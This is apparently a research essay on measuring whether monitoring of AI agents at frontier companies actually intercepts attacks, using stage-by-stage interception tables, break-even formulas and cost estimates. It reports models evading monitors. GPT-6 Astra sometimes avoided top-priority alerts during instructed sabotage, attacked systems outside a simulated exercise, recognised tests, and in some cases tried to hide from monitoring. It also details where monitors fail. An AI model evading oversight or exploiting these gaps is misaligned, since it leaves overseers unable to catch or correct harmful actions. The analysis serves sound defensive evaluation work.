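OpenAI has also tested a later stage, in which its monitoring system gives each problem a priority and pages the security team only for the highest. In tests where researchers told GPT-6 Astra to commit sabotage, the model sometimes avoided the highest priority. This result is more useful than a flag rate, which counts an attack as detected even if it gets a low-priority flag that nobody looks at for days.

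### From flagged attacks to intercepted ones

A company intercepts an attack only if five stages all succeed. The monitor must cover the run and flag it, later filters must keep the flag, a reviewer must escalate it, and the response must come before the damage. The figures in this table are illustrative and do not describe any company.

| Stage | Share that passes | Attacks left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
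| The monitor covers the run | 90% | 900 |
| The monitor flags it | 80% | 720 |
| Later filters keep the flag | 70% | 504 |
| A reviewer escalates it | 60% | 302 |
| The response arrives in time | 50% | 151 |

The company intercepts 15% of attacks, although its monitor flags 80% of them. A perfect monitor would raise interception only to 19%, while a response that always arrived in time would double it to 30%. A company that reports only the flag rate may therefore spend money on improving its monitor when speeding up its response would stop more attacks.

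Each share has to be measured on attacks that passed the previous stage. Suppose half of all attacks are obvious and half are subtle. The monitor flags all the obvious ones and 60% of the subtle ones, or 80% overall. If reviewers saw every attack, they would escalate all the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, or 60% overall. Multiplying the two averages gives 48%, but the true share that passes both stages is 56%, because a higher proportion of the flagged attacks are obvious. Among subtle attacks, the share is 12%. The simplest way to avoid the mistake is to send the same test attacks through the whole process and report the results separately for obvious and subtle ones.

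Which runs a monitor covers can matter more than how well it works on them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states, based on later tests, that OpenAI's production safeguards at the time would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. If that is right, the agents succeeded because they ran in an evaluation that lacked those safeguards. Nobody could have predicted this from the flag rate on covered runs.

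The most telling real example concerns timing. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that staff stopped the run 2.5 hours after the review began. Almost nine tenths of the delay came after a correct flag had reached a reviewer.

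Anthropic's reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, which is fast enough to catch slow sabotage of a research project but far too slow for a data leak. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it. A large incident would also slow the reviews. At 50 a week, reviewers would need almost two years to review 5,000 flags, although a company could presumably find more reviewers in an emergency.

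Late detection still has some value, because the company can repair damage or fix the model before the next attack. OpenAI sees monitoring as valuable mainly because it shows the company how its models misbehave, and considers protection against individual actions an additional layer. In the table, the response to 151 attacks comes too late. If each late response still prevents 30% of the harm from its attack on average, the company prevents about 20% of the total harm instead of 15%.

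### Subtracting what other safeguards would have stopped

Some of the 151 intercepted attacks would have failed even without the monitor. An access control might have blocked the agent, or a colleague might have noticed the change to the code. If other safeguards would have stopped 51 of them, the monitor prevents only 100 additional attacks from succeeding per 1,000 attempted, or 10%.

A company can measure this by running each test attack twice in a closed test environment, once with the monitor's alarms and once with silent alarms like those in the kidney trial. The overlap is probably largest for obvious attacks, which also raise the flag rate.

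GovAI's recommendations would let outsiders estimate how many attacks a company's monitoring intercepts, but not how many of those the company would have stopped without it. They also leave out what monitoring costs.

### Costs on honest runs

A company can't measure the cost of monitoring from test attacks, because almost all of that cost falls on honest runs. It has to compare ordinary work with and without the monitor. The main costs are computing power, reviewers' time, delay and legitimate work that the monitor blocks. An offline monitor causes little delay and blocks nothing, but its response often comes too late. A monitor that acts before each command responds sooner but interferes more. An immediate response would double the number of interceptions in the table, so it would be worthwhile if the total cost of monitoring less than doubled.

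Reviewers' time depends heavily on which flags a company investigates. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, the monitor gave 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs a severity of 3 or more on a scale from 0 to 4, and 13.6% of the runs a severity of 1 or 2. At 15 minutes per run, reviewing the first group would take 8.5 hours and the second about 1,850 hours. Estimates of the time spent on false alarms therefore have to use the same severity threshold as the flag rate.

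Computing costs also vary widely. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's classifiers for policy violations in model outputs once added 23% to computing costs. Anthropic reduced this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a second check, which uses more compute, only on the small share of traffic that looked risky. These classifiers do a different job from monitors that read an agent's whole transcript, so the percentages give only a rough idea of the range.

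### The break-even probability

Let $\pi$ be the probability that a run is an attack, $A$ the added interception rate, $H$ the harm from an attack that succeeds, and $C$ the cost of monitoring per run. The net benefit per run is

$$\pi A H-C,$$

so monitoring is worth its cost if $\pi$ exceeds the break-even probability

$$\pi^*=\frac{C}{A H}.$$

Suppose monitoring costs 1 unit per run, an attack does 1,000 units of harm, and no other safeguard would have stopped the intercepted attacks. If monitoring intercepts 15% of attacks, it breaks even when the probability that a run is an attack is $1/150$, or 0.67%. A company that mistook its 80% flag rate for the interception rate would calculate $1/800$, or 0.125%. If one run in 300 were an attack, that company would expect a net gain of 1.67 units per run but would lose 0.5. If other safeguards would have stopped a third of the intercepted attacks,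 the break-even probability rises to 1%.

$\pi^*$ is the attack rate above which the whole monitoring system has a positive net benefit, whereas the threshold $p_t$ in decision curve analysis applies to a single run.

Large companies may find it easier to think in attacks per week. The flag rates in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* imply that Anthropic's most-used internal platform produces at least 50 million transcripts a week. Suppose each transcript costs $1 in computing, an attack does $10 million of damage and the company intercepts 15% of attacks. If monitoring adds 1% to computing costs, it costs $500,000 a week and breaks even at about one attack every three weeks. If it adds 23%, it breaks even at almost eight attacks a week. The dollar figures are invented, but they show that a phrase like "significant compute cost" is too vague to tell whether monitoring is worthwhile.

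Nobody knows the real rate of attacks, and rates measured in simulations can depend on a line in the instructions. The UK's AISI put GPT-6 Astra in simulated security exercises where internet access seemed to be available by accident. OpenAI reports that the model attacked systems outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not specify whether internet use was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The first rate is about 30 times the second, and neither measures how often such situations arise in ordinary work.

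Verbal ratings don't solve the problem either. According to the commentary on Anthropic's risk report, the company raised its rating of misalignment risk to "low", although it thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low". Neither term can be compared with a break-even probability of 0.67%.

A log without confirmed attacks gives only an upper limit on the rate of attacks. OpenAI reserves its highest severity rating for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan, and no action by GPT-6 Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol received that rating in any of the 54,218 tasks. If the monitor never missed such a plan, the true rate for each model in these tasks is very probably below 1 in 18,000, by the usual rule of dividing 3 by the number of cases. If the monitor caught only 10% of such plans, the rate could be as high as 1 in 1,800. The more attacks a monitor misses, the less a log without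 attacks shows that attacks are rare, so a company can't use such a log to argue that a weak monitor is good enough.

### Reporting a range

Since most of these numbers are uncertain, a company should report a range for each one and show how the conclusion depends on those ranges. Suppose it estimates coverage at 85–95%, flagging at 60–90%, survival of later filters at 50–80%, escalation at 40–70%, and timely response at 20–60%. Multiplying the low ends gives an interception rate of 2%, and the high ends give 29%.

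All five shares are unlikely to be at their low ends if the errors are unrelated. But the errors may well be related, since an attack subtle enough to escape the monitor may also look harmless to a reviewer. Testing the whole process would narrow the range. If the company intercepted 15 of 100 test attacks, the 95% interval would be about 9% to 23%. That interval accounts for the small number of test attacks, but not for any differences between test attacks and real ones.

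The next table shows how common attacks must be for monitoring to break even, with the harm measured in units of the monitoring cost per run.

| Added interception | Harm of 1,000 | Harm of 100,000 | Harm of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 in 20 runs | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 15% | 1 in 150 | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 1.5 million |
| 29% | 1 in 290 | 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 2.9 million |

If a reader thinks that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 runs is an attack, this monitoring isn't worthwhile in any row of the table when an attack does 1,000 units of harm, and it is worthwhile in every row when an attack does 10 million. At 100,000 units, the answer depends on both the interception rate and the attack rate, so better measurements of them would be valuable in that case.

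The table also shows that the estimate of harm can matter more than that of detection. Interception varies by a factor of about 14 between the top and bottom rows, while harm varies by a factor of 10,000 between the columns. A company can justify almost any monitoring by assuming a large enough catastrophe, so it should say what kind of attack its harm figure refers to. It should also use an interception rate for that kind of attack, since an average calculated mostly from minor violations may not apply to the worst ones.

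### What test attacks can establish

Companies can use test attacks to compare two monitors on the same cases, find which stage loses the most attacks, and check whether a change has made the system worse. Test attacks can also prove that a weakness exists. In 2026, outside testers spent three weeks examining parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring, then three weeks examining parts of OpenAI's. METR reports that they found several new vulnerabilities at each company. Such findings are useful even without a detection rate, because the company can fix each weakness. Finding none in three weeks would have been much weaker evidence that none existed.

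An average over test attacks can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a company tests ten kinds of attack equally often and intercepts 95% of nine kinds but only 5% of the tenth. The average is 86%, which is a fair estimate if agents misbehave by accident in all ten ways equally often. But an agent that deliberately chose the tenth kind every time would be intercepted only 5% of the time. With a cost of 1 and a harm of 1,000, the break-even probability is 0.12% at the 86% interception rate and 2% at the 5% rate. The company should report both figures, because nobody can yet say which kind of agent it will face.

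The worst case is also hard to find. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, found that a monitor's miss rate on the same tasks ranged from 0.2% to 23%, depending on how they produced the test attacks. If the other four stages in the first table stayed the same, the higher miss rate would lower interception only from 19% to 15%. But attacks that get past a monitor more often may also get past filters and reviewers more often, which would make the drop larger.

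Making test attacks realistic is hard because the most serious attacks have never happened. Apollo Research, the organisation behind *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, has tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by inserting failures of varying severity into real transcripts, which at least makes the surrounding work realistic. Replaying a real incident, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face attack, is more realistic, but it covers only one case, which everyone already knows about. The company may also have changed its safeguards because of that incident, so passing the replay is weak evidence that its monitor would catch the next one.

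Models may behave differently when they suspect a test. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. In Apollo Research's tests of the same model, the figure was 41% to 51%, depending on how much the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

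A model's suspicion that it is being tested is mainly a problem for estimating $\pi$, the rate at which attacks happen. It matters less when researchers instruct the model to attack, because they want to know whether the safeguards would catch the attack, not whether the model would choose it. For the same reason, these tests can't be used to estimate $\pi$. Reviewers are also likely to look harder when they suspect a test, so planted attacks probably overstate how many real attacks reviewers would catch.

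Detection counts also miss deterrence. If an agent refrains from an attack because it expects to be caught, there is nothing to detect, and the monitor gets no credit. With $\pi_0$ for the attack rate without monitoring and $\pi_1$ for the rate with it, the net benefit per run is

$$\big[\pi_0-\pi_1(1-A)\big]H-C.$$

Suppose monitoring reduces attacks from 0.5% to 0.3% of runs and intercepts 15% of the remaining attacks. If each successful attack does 1,000 units of harm and monitoring costs 1 unit per run, interceptions save only 0.45 units per run, so monitoring appears to lose 0.55. Including the 2 units per run saved by the drop in attacks gives a net benefit of 1.45.

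Merely knowing about monitoring can also lead a model to try to evade it. OpenAI saw this in some cases with GPT-6 Astra, but not with GPT-5.6 Sol. If monitoring left the attack rate at 0.5% but agents hid their attacks well enough to reduce interception to 5%, the company would lose 0.75 units per run. Training can create the same problem if a model learns to avoid the monitor's alarms. Anthropic says it modified the classifier it uses during training to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

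Researchers can't measure either effect from finished transcripts, because the agents in them have already acted. They could instead run the same simulated tasks with and without telling agents about the monitor, much as AISI compared two versions of its instructions. They would have to count all harmful actions by inspecting the results of each run directly, since a fall in the monitor's alarms could mean fewer attacks or better-hidden ones. Even then, agents that recognise the simulation may respond to monitoring differently in real work.
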